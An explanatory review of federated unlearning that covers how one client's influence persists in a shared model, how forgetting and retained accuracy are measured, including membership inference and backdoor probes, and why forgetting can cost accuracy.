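# The trade-off between forgetting a client's data and keeping accuracy in federated learning

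## Federated learning and requests to delete a client's data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the altered copy to a central server, which merges the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the technique in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, whose photos and typed text are useful for training but too private to collect. Google has since used federated learning for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard, and other groups have used it to predict loan defaults and the oxygen needs of COVID-19 patients, as Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*.

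In federated learning, a client's data shapes the shared model even though the data never leaves the client. Deleting the data from the client's own machines therefore doesn't change the model, which the other clients continue to use. Federated unlearning is the attempt to remove one client's influence from a trained model while keeping the model accurate for the other clients. These two goals can conflict because a neural network uses the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for every client.

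### One round of federated averaging

The standard training method is federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the same paper. Training proceeds in rounds of four steps each.

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them the current parameters $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client trains from $w_t$ on its own data. It splits the data into small batches and, for each batch, moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of the model's error. It may pass over its data several times.
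3. The client sends its new parameters $w_{t+1}^{i}$ to the server.
4. The server takes a weighted average, which becomes the starting point of the next round:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of examples client $i$ holds and $n$ is the total over the clients in that round, so a client with more data gets more weight in the average. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition networks trained from different random starting points produced a bad network, while averaging two trained from the same starting point produced one better than either. FedAvg relies on a shared starting point in every round, which is also how one client's data influences all the other clients' models.

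Suppose three clients hold 500, 300 and 200 examples, and all take part in every round. Their weights in the average are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the third client leaves, the total falls to 800, and the other two have weights of 500/800 = 0.625 and 300/800 = 0.375 in every later average. However, they still start from parameters that the third client helped to train.

A client's data can affect a model even after the client leaves. In a model with one parameter, suppose the parameter starts at 0 and local training moves it halfway to the value that best fits each client's data, which is 2 for the first client, 4 for the second and 10 for the third. In round one the clients return 1, 2 and 5, and the server averages these with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to get 2.1. Without the third client, and with the other two weights rescaled to sum to 1, the average would have been 1.375. If the third client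 leaves after round one, the other two start round two from 2.1 and return 2.05 and 3.05, which average to 2.425. Had the third client never joined, they would have started from 1.375 and the average would have been 2.0625. The third client's round-one update therefore still shifts the model by 0.3625 at the end of round two.

Subtracting what the client once added does not repair this. The client shifted the first average by 0.725, but taking 0.725 off the second-round model gives 1.7, which is too low because the later training had already undone half of the shift. Ng and colleagues write that in real systems, too, later states of the model depend on the earlier updates, so removing the stored updates is not enough. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Unlearning*, call this spread of a client's influence into later models "knowledge permeation". The server may not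 have kept the updates anyway, since McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store them once it had applied them.

In the toy model, the gap halves with each round and would eventually vanish. This is not guaranteed in a deep network, because two training histories can lead to quite different parameters. Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning*, measured how much one client's data affects a real model. They trained an image classifier for 100 rounds with the client in the federation, and again without it. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy on unseen test images hardly changed when the clients' data were alike. It was 78.72% with the client and 79.37% without. On that client's own training images, the figures were 87.00% and 76.80%. On a dataset of bird photographs, they were 99.50% and 68.00%. Ordinary test accuracy can therefore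 stay almost the same even when a client's influence is clear from the model's accuracy on that client's own data.

### Who asks for deletion, and of what

The reason papers cite most often for deleting a client's data is the right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. A person can have personal data erased without undue delay on grounds such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, with exceptions that include scientific research that erasure would seriously impair (EUR-Lex, 2016). The right belongs to the person whom the data concern. A hospital or bank that leaves a federation has no such right of its own, and would presumably rely on its agreement with the other members or pass on requests from its patients or customers. Whether the law applies to a model's parameters must be assessed case by case, according to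 the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which counts a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. Another reason for deletion is that a client's faulty or malicious data have harmed the model. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, simulate this case by falsifying one client's training labels. Whatever the reason, the server cannot train in reverse on the client's data, because it received only parameters. In systems that encrypt the individual contributions before adding them up, it could not inspect even those.

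Requests also differ in scope. *Client unlearning* removes the influence of everything that one client contributed. *Class unlearning* removes one category of data across all clients, so that the model can no longer recognise it. *Sample unlearning* removes chosen examples and leaves the rest of that client's data in place. Romandini and colleagues observe that client unlearning is sample unlearning applied to all of a client's samples, and that it coincides with class unlearning when one client holds a whole class and nothing else. Which type a request calls for depends on who the client is. If each client is one person's phone, a request to erase everything that person contributed is client unlearning. If the client is a hospital, one patient's request is sample unlearning, and client unlearning applies only when the hospital itself leaves. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023) stress in *Exploring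 Federated Unlearning* that unlearning removes the data's influence on the model; deleting raw data from devices is a separate task.

In client unlearning, the main subject from here on, the *target client* is the one whose data the model must forget, the *retained clients* are those who stay, and the *original model* is the shared model before any unlearning. Liu and colleagues divide the methods by whether the target client helps. In active unlearning, it stays for a while and computes on its own data, which gives the method direct access to what the model must forget. In passive unlearning, it leaves at once, and the server and retained clients have to work from stored history or the retained data. Romandini and colleagues warn that a malicious target client could use active unlearning to plant a backdoor or damage the model.

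### The retrained model as the reference

Researchers judge whether forgetting has succeeded by comparing the resulting model with a *retrained model*, which is trained from scratch on the retained clients only and so cannot contain the target client's influence. Unlearning methods try to avoid this retraining because it repeats all the rounds and needs clients who may no longer be available.

Nguyen and Pham write the retrained model as

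$$w_{\text{retrain}}^{\star}=\mathcal{A}\big(\{\mathcal{D}_i\}_{i\in \text{retained}};\ \xi\big)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the original training procedure, $\mathcal{D}_i$ is client $i$'s dataset and $\xi$ stands for the randomness in the starting parameters, the choice of clients and the optimisation. The $\xi$ is easy to overlook. A second retraining with other random choices gives other parameters, so there is a whole distribution of retrained models, and an unlearned model cannot be expected to equal any particular one.

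*Exact unlearning* produces a model from that same distribution, as if the target client had never taken part. Full retraining is the plainest way of doing it. *Approximate unlearning* settles for a model that is close, usually by adjusting the original one, and gains speed in return. Romandini and colleagues express the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two are the same:

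$$\mathrm{KL}\big(g(w_{\text{unlearn}}),\,g(w_{\text{retrain}})\big)=0 \quad\text{or}\quad <\epsilon$$

The function $g$ is anything an observer might compute from the parameters to extract information about the deleted data. A divergence of zero makes the two models indistinguishable, and a divergence below a small $\epsilon$ makes them approximately so. Liu and colleagues use a weaker definition, which requires only that the unlearned model perform comparably to the retrained one, with "full consistency" if the two make the same predictions on a given set of samples. A model could meet this definition and still carry traces of the target client in its parameters or in the confidence of its predictions. "Approximate" can therefore mean anything from a proven bound to a similar accuracy figure, and a claim of approximate unlearning is hard to interpret without knowing which is meant.

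### Two aims, two tolerances

Nguyen and Pham state the aims of unlearning as a pair of conditions on the loss. Let $F_i(w)$ be the average loss of a model with parameters $w$ on client $i$'s data. The retained loss $F_{\text{ret}}$ averages this over the retained clients in proportion to their data, and the target loss $F_{\text{tar}}$ is the loss on the target client's data. In the three-client case, $F_{\text{ret}}=0.625F_1+0.375F_2$ and $F_{\text{tar}}=F_3$. An unlearned model is acceptable if

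$$F_{\text{ret}}(w_{\text{unlearn}})-F_{\text{ret}}(w_{\text{retrain}}^{\star})\le\delta$$

$$\big|F_{\text{tar}}(w_{\text{unlearn}})-F_{\text{tar}}(w_{\text{retrain}}^{\star})\big|\le\varepsilon_f$$

The first condition is one-sided. A model may do better than the retrained model for the retained clients, but it may do worse only by $\delta$. The retrained model also loses any accuracy that the federation loses merely because the target client's data are gone, so $\delta$ limits only the further damage that the method does. The second condition has an absolute value, so it limits the target loss in both directions. A target loss that is too low means that the model still retains the influence of the target client's data, while one that is too high means over-forgetting, where the model does worse on those data than a model that never saw them.

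Some invented losses show how the conditions work together, with $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon_f=0.10$.

| Model | Retained loss | Target loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.40 | 0.90 | the reference |
| Original model | 0.38 | 0.30 | fails the second condition: still remembers |
| Model after too strong a forgetting step | 0.43 | 3.00 | fails the second condition: over-forgetting |
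| Model with general damage | 0.70 | 0.95 | fails the first condition |
| Successful unlearning | 0.44 | 0.85 | meets both |

Under the second condition, accuracy on the target client's data can be too low as well as too high, but experiments do not always account for this. Nguyen and Pham rank methods by how low this accuracy falls. In their test on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) with very dissimilar clients, the retrained model scores 6.93% on the target client's data and one version of their method scores 0%, which they count as the best result. Their own definition implies that a score closer to 6.93% would be better.

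The first condition can also hold when one retained client's loss rises a lot, because $F_{\text{ret}}$ is an average. If one of 64 equally sized clients leaves, the loss of a single retained client could rise by 3.15 while the average over the remaining 63 stayed within 0.05.

### Non-IID data

The difficulty of meeting both conditions depends a good deal on how similar the clients' data are. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients if each client's dataset resembles a random sample from the common pool. In that case, the loss on one client's data equals, on average, the loss on all clients' data. Real clients' data are usually non-IID; one person photographs dogs, for example, and another photographs receipts. To test an extreme case, McMahan and colleagues sorted images of handwritten digits by label and divided them among 100 clients so that most clients had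 only two different digits. With otherwise equal settings, a small network reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds on IID data but needed 229 rounds on this split.

Most experiments now use a method that lets researchers adjust how much the clients' data differ. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of proportions that add up to one. A parameter called alpha ($\alpha$) sets how uneven the lists are. All clients approach the same mix as alpha grows, and each has a single class as alpha nears zero. When the mixes were very uneven and five of 100 clients took part in each round, FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to around 35%, compared with 86% for training on the pooled data. Changing the server's update rule recovered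 most of the lost accuracy.

The same alpha can mean different things in different papers. Hsu and colleagues multiply alpha by the overall class proportions, so with ten equally common classes each class gets a parameter of $\alpha/10$. The more usual form, which *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) describes, gives each class the full $\alpha$, so an alpha of 1 in the first form equals an alpha of 0.1 in the second. With ten classes, a class makes up 10% of a client's data on average in both forms, but at an alpha of 1 the standard deviation of that share is about 21 percentage points in the first form and 9 in the second. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) uses a third scheme, in which the draw divides each class among the clients. An alpha of 0.05 there leaves clients with only two or three classes, and the FedAvg weights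 vary too because the draws do not fix how much data each client receives.

On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and Pham's retrained model reaches 86.93% accuracy on retained data with an alpha of 1 and 55.28% with an alpha of 0.1, so much of the difficulty exists before any unlearning method is applied.

Uneven data can also make a departed client easier to forget. Romandini and colleagues simulated 500 clients, with 4% of them training in each round, and had one client leave at round 50 of 100. With IID data, the model did better on that client's training examples in every remaining round than a model that had never seen them. With non-IID data, the difference disappeared within a few rounds. They connect this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose what it learned earlier as it adapts to new data. A model that drifts towards whichever clients trained last can also lose what it learned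 from retained clients.

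## How forgetting and retained accuracy are measured

Several measurements are needed to check whether an unlearned model meets the two conditions on retained and target loss, because a model can match the retrained model on one measure and be far from it on another. In most cases the goal is to match the retrained model's score, which is seldom zero.

### Forgetting accuracy

Forgetting accuracy is the share of the target client's examples on which the unlearned model agrees with the client's labels. In a real federation, only the target client can compute it, since nobody else holds the data. For an ordinary client, even a model retrained without its data scores high, because other clients' data contains the same patterns. If one hospital withdraws its X-rays, the model can still learn what pneumonia looks like from the other hospitals' X-rays.

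Romandini and colleagues compared models trained with and without a particular client, using non-IID clients (an alpha of 0.1). On CIFAR-100, the model trained with the client classified 94.60% of that client's training images correctly, and the model trained without it classified 67.34% correctly. On photographs of aircraft, the figures were 88.24% and 58.82%. The CIFAR-100 client's data therefore account for about 27 percentage points of accuracy, and a method that removes their influence should lower accuracy on those images to about 67%. To reach 0%, the model would have to lose things it learned from the retained clients or learn to give wrong answers.

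High accuracy on deleted data does not prove that a model failed to forget it. In *Federated Unlearning in the Wild*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave nine clients images of digits from three different collections and had the first client forget its zeros. After that client deleted the images and retrained, the model's accuracy on them was still 97.90%, down from 98.95%. Huang and colleagues count this as a failure to forget and attribute it to the similarity of the clients' data. But the other clients also held zeros, so a model that had never seen the first client's zeros might have scored about as well. The experiment can't show whether the score reflects a failure to forget, because the other clients did not retrain and kept a model that the deleted images had influenced.

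They also tried setting to zero the neurons that respond most strongly to the digit. This reduced accuracy on zeros to 0% for all nine clients, including the eight that had not asked for any data to be forgotten, and cut overall accuracy from 94.09% to 87.16%. Huang and colleagues call this over-forgetting, but the method would rank first if methods were ranked by lowest forgetting accuracy.

### Backdoors, flipped images and false labels

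Researchers can measure forgetting more clearly by giving the target client something that no other client has, such as a backdoor. In *Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?*, Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022) used a federation of five clients. They stamped a 3-by-3-pixel pattern on 66% of the target client's images and changed the labels of those images to a single answer, such as "truck" for CIFAR-10. The backdoor success rate is the share of stamped test images for which the model gives that answer. It is high in the original model and should fall after unlearning to the retrained model's rate, which is low but not necessarily zero, since any model sometimes mistakes a stamped image for a truck.

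In a second test, Halimi and colleagues tried to make the target client's data unlike everyone else's by mirroring its images left to right and keeping the correct labels. Successful forgetting should then lower accuracy on mirrored test images. This works for handwritten digits and letters, many of which look wrong when mirrored, but it failed on CIFAR-10, where objects such as trucks still look normal. The retrained model scored 71.14% on mirrored CIFAR-10 images, about the same as on regular ones, without ever having trained on a mirrored image. Halimi and colleagues dropped CIFAR-10 from the test. An ordinary client is more like the CIFAR-10 case than the digit and letter cases, because its data resembles other clients' data.

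False labels work in the same way as backdoors. In Nguyen and Pham's experiments, the target client's labels are wrong, so a model that never learned them predicts the true labels and has a forgetting accuracy close to zero. Their retrained model, for example, scores 0.27% on CIFAR-100 with an alpha of 0.1. A score this low is expected here, but it would be a sign of damage if the client's labels were correct.

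A low backdoor success rate is good evidence that a model has forgotten a malicious client's trigger, but much weaker evidence that it has forgotten an ordinary client's data, such as a hospital's patient records. A trigger is one strong association that no retained client needs, so a method can remove it with little loss of accuracy for those clients. An ordinary client's influence lies partly in features that the retained clients also use and partly in faint traces of single examples. Romandini and colleagues write that backdoored samples are hard to remove, so a method that removes them should do even better on regular data. That follows only if both kinds of influence are stored in the model in the same way, and these differences give reason to doubt that they are.

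### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data. The simplest kind flags any example whose loss falls below a threshold, because models tend to have a lower loss on examples they trained on. Shokri and colleagues introduced a more elaborate kind, in which the attacker first trains *shadow models*, which imitate the real model, on known data and learns from them how a model responds to examples it trained on and examples it didn't. In tests of unlearning, the attacker usually has to tell forgotten examples from examples the model never saw.

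The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the attack rates a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5, or 50%, means the attack does no better than chance. Nguyen and Pham rank unlearning methods by how close their AUC is to a retrained model's, not by how close it is to 50%. On CIFAR-100 with an alpha of 1, the retrained model has an AUC of 62.15%. It wasn't trained on the target client's data, so the excess over 50% can't come from memorizing that data, and may come from other differences between the two groups of examples that the attack compares. Two of the unlearning methods they tested score 50.45% and 50.20%, so ranking by distance from 50% would favor them even though their retained accuracies are 14.46% and 2.12%.

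An AUC of 0.5 after unlearning also means little unless the AUC was higher before. *Fed-FBD* (2026) describes a system that splits the model into blocks, and reports AUCs within 0.005 of 0.5 on three datasets before any unlearning. The paper attributes this to the design, in which no block sees enough of a client's data to memorise single examples. That may well be right, but because the AUC was already near 0.5, a similar AUC afterwards can't show that the unlearning step removed anything.

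*The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) found that an example that is safe from attack can become exposed after other examples are removed from the training data. An auditor who had declared the example forgotten would then have to withdraw that verdict. An attacker could also expose a particular person's data by choosing which other examples to have deleted.

Results also depend on how good the attack is. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) argued that weak attacks had made unlearning methods seem more private than they were, and Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, measured how large the error can be. Most tests apply one rule to all examples. They also choose the forgotten examples at random, so the model had hardly memorised most of them. Naderloui and colleagues instead trained 90 shadow models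 to learn, for each example, how a model responds if it has learned and then forgotten that example, and how it responds if it never saw it. Their attack checks which pattern the real model's response fits better.

Naderloui and colleagues tried the per-example attack on Scrub, a method that pushes the model's predictions on the forgotten data away from the original ones while holding its other predictions in place. For randomly chosen images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the usual attack had an AUC of 49.6%, which looks like complete forgetting, but the per-example attack reached 59.7%. It reached 69.5% on strongly memorised images that were mixed in with others to be forgotten. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen images, it caught 10.9% of these memorised images, compared with 1.0% for the usual attack. They trained their models on pooled data, so the figures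 may be different in a federation. The usual attack has the same weakness there, though, because an average over many barely memorised examples can hide a few that remain easy to detect.

### Over-forgetting as a clue to membership

Over-forgetting can reveal which data the model has forgotten. In the earlier table of invented losses, the over-forgetting model had a loss of 3.00 on the target client's data, compared with 0.90 for the retrained model. An attacker who knows that unseen data of this kind usually give losses near 0.90 can identify the deleted examples by their unusually high losses.

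Over-forgetting can leave the forgotten data with higher loss than data the model never saw. A simple attack that treats low loss as a sign of membership might then score an AUC of 0.2. The attacker can reverse the rule and get 0.8, so an AUC far below 0.5 is as bad as one equally far above it. A table that treats lower AUC as better would wrongly present 0.2 as excellent privacy. Losses with no upper limit make over-forgetting easy to cause.

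An attacker who has the model from both before and after unlearning can infer more than one who has only the later model. In a federation, any retained client that kept a copy of the earlier model could be such an attacker. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) reached an AUC of 0.89 using both models, even though the model generalised well. *Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning* (2025) used the change in parameters to infer the labels of the forgotten data. With IID clients, the attack always succeeded when a whole client or class was forgotten, and succeeded between 62.3% and 93% of the time when a client deleted only 1% of its data. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that the two models together also expose the membership of retained data. Complete forgetting would not prevent such comparisons, because a retrained model also differs from the original.

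### Similarity to the retrained model

Another approach is to compare the unlearned model directly with a retrained one. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, divides them into checks of a model's parameters and checks of its behaviour.

The usual parameter check measures the distance between the unlearned model's parameters and the retrained model's. This distance should be small, but because retraining is itself random, it is fairer to compare it with the distance between two retrained models. Even a large distance may not matter, since two networks can have the same hidden units in a different order and give identical answers.

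Checks on behaviour can be as simple as comparing test accuracies, although two models with the same accuracy may get different examples right. Romandini and colleagues describe a measure that compares the model's output on the forgotten data with a uniform distribution, in which every class is equally likely, and treats a difference of zero as complete forgetting. For an ordinary client, this is the wrong target, as is zero accuracy, because a retrained model gives informed answers on much of that client's data.

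Naderloui and colleagues used a finer test, in which an evaluator sees a response from either the unlearned model or a retrained one and has to guess which. If the two are indistinguishable, the evaluator is right half the time. They applied this to a method that deletes the model's smallest parameters and then trains it further on the retained data. Their membership attack told forgotten examples from unseen ones with only 54.4% accuracy, but the evaluator told the method's responses from a retrained model's 81.1% of the time. An attack can thus fail to identify which examples a model has forgotten even when the model is still quite unlike one that never saw them. Balordi, Stella and colleagues (2025) warn of the opposite problem in *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem*. A new model that learns by imitating the original often picks up its membership signals too,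 and can pass one audit while still holding the information.

All of these comparisons require a retrained model, which researchers can train for an experiment but the operator of a large federation usually can't.

### Retained accuracy and the original population

Retained accuracy is the unlearned model's accuracy on the retained clients' data, or on test data that represents it. Some papers divide this by the retrained model's accuracy. Balordi and colleagues, for example, report a normalised accuracy of about 0.9. The same ratio can mean different losses in percentage points, depending on the retrained model's accuracy. A ratio of 0.9 is a loss of 8.7 points if the retrained model scores 86.93%, but 5.5 points if it scores 55.28%.

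Accuracy on the original population is a different measure because the test data includes examples like the target client's. It can fall even when unlearning works perfectly. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, the original model scores 80% on each, and the target client held all the training examples of one class.

| Model | Nine retained classes | Lost class | Original population |
|---|---|---|---|
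| Original model | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Retrained model | 80% | 0% | 72% |
| Unlearned model | 76% | 0% | 68.4% |

The unlearned model is 11.6 points worse than the original on the whole population. It loses 8 of those points because the data are gone, and only 3.6 because the method damaged the model. Comparing an unlearned model only with the original doesn't separate these two losses. Removing a client's data can also raise accuracy. In Romandini and colleagues' non-IID experiments, leaving one client out of training lowered test accuracy on aircraft from 58.36% to 54.64%, but raised it on birds from 57.37% to 59.13%.

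Averages can also hide serious damage to a few examples or clients. In Naderloui and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, four methods kept between 94.42% and 97.58% accuracy on the retained training data, compared with 99.79% for the retrained model. On the retained examples that models memorise most strongly, the four methods averaged 64.67%, while the retrained model scored 96.19%. In Huang and colleagues' tests on photographs, accuracy on the forgotten class dropped by 26% for a client that had not asked for any data to be forgotten.

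### A ruined model that passes the forgetting tests

A model that no longer works at all can still get excellent forgetting scores. FedRecovery subtracts the target client's accumulated contributions from the finished model and adds random noise to make the result statistically hard to tell from a retrained model. Nguyen and Pham ran it on CIFAR-100 with an alpha of 0.1. Their comparison also included GDFA, which fine-tunes copies of the model on the target client's data to find what they learn from it, then subtracts that from the shared model.

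| Model | Forgetting accuracy | Membership AUC | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.27% | 51.44% | 55.17% |
| GDFA | 0.86% | 52.42% | 42.15% |
| FedRecovery | 0.86% | 49.96% | 1.03% |
| Random guessing (expected) | 1% | 50% | 1% |

FedRecovery's retained accuracy of 1.03% is about what guessing gives with 100 classes, yet it seems to succeed on the first two measures, and its AUC is even closer to 50% than the retrained model's. A model whose answers have nothing to do with the images will match the false labels about 1% of the time by chance, and it will treat members and non-members alike. FedRecovery therefore passes both forgetting tests because its model has lost everything it learned. GDFA has exactly the same forgetting accuracy, but its model still classifies 42.15% of the retained data correctly. Nguyen and Pham were testing a rival method of their own, and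 FedRecovery might do better with other settings, but a model that had lost everything could still pass both forgetting tests.

Forgetting and retained accuracy should also be measured at the same point in training, since recovery training changes both. Halimi and colleagues' main charts show backdoor success after one round of recovery training but accuracy on clean images after five. They also plot both measures round by round, so readers can check whether the backdoor returned between those rounds.

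### Verification by clients and auditors

These measurements assume that whoever runs them is honest. A client that has left a federation must normally trust the server's claim to have carried out the request. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes completeness (the data's influence is gone) from correctness (the server ran the procedure it promised). Tests on the finished model can't establish correctness, because a dishonest server could invent the results.

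They discuss three kinds of stronger evidence.

- A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets the server show it ran the algorithm without revealing any data. Such proofs are slow and large for big models, and the GDPR normally allows only one month to act on a request.
- Secure hardware can sign a report that it loaded the right code. This is much faster, but the hardware has little memory and the report does not guarantee that the code ran to the end.
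- A shared ledger can keep a record of requests and model updates that is hard to falsify.

All three concern only whether the server followed the procedure, which may itself work poorly. A server could have run FedRecovery faithfully on CIFAR-100, passed such checks, and still produced a useless model.

Other proposals give the client more control. In VeriFi, which Romandini and colleagues describe, the departing client chooses *markers* from its own data, such as examples on which the model's loss is high or varies a lot between rounds. It fine-tunes its local model on them and later checks how far the shared model has forgotten them. In *PrivEraserVerify*, Goswami (2026) proposes fingerprints that let participants confirm the unlearning without relying on a central authority. Because a server may ignore an unlearning request, *EFU* (2025) encrypts the clients' updates in a way that enforces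 the unlearning and hides the request from the server. How much the model forgets still depends on the client's unlearning method.

Evidence that a model has forgotten data can also leak that data. *Verifiably Forgotten?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a scheme in which the target client sends an auditor one *gradient difference* for each forgotten example. A gradient lists how the loss would change with each parameter, and the client subtracts the gradient under the unlearned model from the gradient under the original. The auditor accepts the proof if the length of every difference is below a threshold. This test of forgetting is flawed because an unchanged model would give differences of zero and pass.

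Zhang and colleagues showed that a curious auditor could also use these differences to reconstruct the forgotten images. The auditor takes a separate set of images, obtains their gradients under both models with the server's help, and trains a network to turn gradient differences back into images. It then feeds the client's proofs into this network. On CIFAR-10, the pixel error of the reconstructions was over 88% lower than with an earlier attack. Their defence changes the direction of each difference, which carries the information about the image, but keeps its length, which is all the auditor checks.

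## Why forgetting a client can cost accuracy

An unlearned model can be less accurate than the original for three reasons. The target client's data may have been useful, in which case even a model retrained without them would be less accurate. The unlearning method may damage weights that the retained clients also use. The retained clients may then train for too few rounds to repair that damage.

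### An example with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight, $w$. The retained clients hold 80% of the data and have an average loss of $(w-1)^2/2$, so a weight of 1 suits them best. The target client holds the other 20% and has a loss of $(w-3)^2/2$, which is lowest at 3. Training on everyone's data minimises

$$F(w)=0.8\,\frac{(w-1)^2}{2}+0.2\,\frac{(w-3)^2}{2}$$

The minimum is at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, which is the original model. The retrained model is at 1.

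| Model | $w$ | Retained loss | Target loss | Loss on everyone's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.4 | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| Retrained model | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Over-forgetting | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.30 |

Moving from 1.4 to 1 raises the target loss from 1.28 to 2 and lowers the retained loss from 0.08 to 0. Forgetting therefore does not harm the retained clients until the model passes the retrained one, at 1. Beyond that point the two aims conflict. Continuing to 0 raises the retained loss to 0.5 and takes the target loss far above the retrained model's, which is more forgetting than is needed.

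A method can overshoot like this because of what it minimises. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, write a common unlearning objective as the retained loss minus $\rho$ times the target loss, with each loss weighted by its share of the data. Setting $\rho$ to 0 gives retraining, and any larger value rewards the model for doing badly on the target client's data. In the example, the minimum is at

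$$w=\frac{4-3\rho}{4-\rho}$$

The weight ends at 1/3 when $\rho=1$. When $\rho=2$, it ends at −1, where the retained loss is 2. As $\rho$ approaches 4, the weight goes to minus infinity. For any $\rho$ above 2/3, the result is farther from the retrained model than the original model was. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) found that methods of this kind can also move a logistic regression model farther from the retrained one, so that leaving it alone would have been better.

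The example is simplified in three ways. It treats the loss on training data as the loss on new data, so the target client's examples can never help anyone else. It has one weight, while a real network has millions and may be able to forget by changing only some of them. Its loss is also convex, with a single minimum that training always finds, whereas a network's loss has many minima.

### When useful data is gone

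More data usually makes a model better on examples it has not seen. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, put a limit on what deletion costs in this respect. They assume a convex loss whose curvature lies between $\mu$ and $L$, $n$ training examples of which $f$ must go, and retained examples that resemble the test data. The expected loss on new data then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

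$$\frac{2L}{\mu}\,(\text{excess loss on the retained data})+\frac{L}{\mu^2}\,\frac{\sigma_\star^2}{n-f}$$

where $\sigma_\star^2$ measures how much the gradients of single examples vary at the best parameters. Retraining to the minimum removes the first term but leaves the second, which grows as $f$ grows. If 200 of 1,000 examples go, the second term is 25% larger than it would be with 1,000 useful examples. Damage and unfinished repair both appear in the first term.

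The limit is looser if someone can choose which examples to delete. Under an extra assumption on the loss, Allouah and colleagues replace the second term with one proportional to $1/n+(f/n)^2$. Deleting 200 of 1,000 examples makes this term 41 times as large as it is with no deletions. Deleting a client with unusual data is closer to this case than to random deletion, because it removes all the client's examples of one kind together.

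Whether forgetting the target client reduces accuracy for the retained clients depends on how much its data differ from theirs. Suppose that training in the one-weight example averages ten noisy readings, each with a variance of 1. Eight are centred on the retained clients' best weight of 1, and two on the target client's best weight of 3. Using only the eight gives an expected excess retained loss of 1/16, or 0.0625. Using all ten reduces the part due to noise to 0.05, but shifts the average towards 3, which adds 0.08 for a total of 0.13. The retained clients are better off without the target client's data. If the target client's best weight were 1.5, the shift would add only 0.005, for a total of 0.055, and removing its data would leave the retained clients slightly worse off. Romandini and colleagues' results for birds and aircraft show that both outcomes occur in practice.

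### When a method damages shared weights

Nguyen and Pham describe the problem from both sides: stronger forgetting may disturb knowledge that the target client shares with retained clients, while protecting that knowledge may leave traces of the target client. Gradients make the idea precise. Let $g_r$ be the gradient of the retained loss and $g_u$ the gradient of an unlearning loss, which is low when the model has forgotten. A small step against a gradient lowers the corresponding loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUPareto*, define *gradient conflict* as

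$$g_u\cdot g_r<0$$

The two gradients are then more than 90 degrees apart, and a small step that follows only the unlearning gradient raises the retained loss.

If the unlearning loss in the example is the negative of the target client's loss, its gradient is $3-w$, while the gradient of the remaining clients' loss is $w-1$. At the original model these gradients are 1.6 and 0.4, so lowering $w$ reduces both losses. At $w=0.5$ they are 2.5 and −0.5, so lowering $w$ further reduces the unlearning loss but raises the remaining clients' loss.

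With many weights, a direction between the two can often still lower both losses despite the conflict. No such direction remains at a point of *Pareto stationarity*, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero:

$$\alpha g_u+(1-\alpha)g_r=0,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

Every weight at or below 1 is Pareto stationary in the example. At 0, for instance, the gradients are 3 and −1, which cancel when multiplied by 1/4 and 3/4. The retrained model is also one of these points, because its retained gradient is zero. Wang and colleagues treat such points as places where unlearning gets stuck, and they designed their algorithm to move past them. In the example this would cause over-forgetting. In a deep network, though, training may reach a stationary point before the model has forgotten enough. Pareto stationarity doesn't measure how much a model has forgotten, since it also holds at $w=3$,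 where the model fits the target client perfectly.

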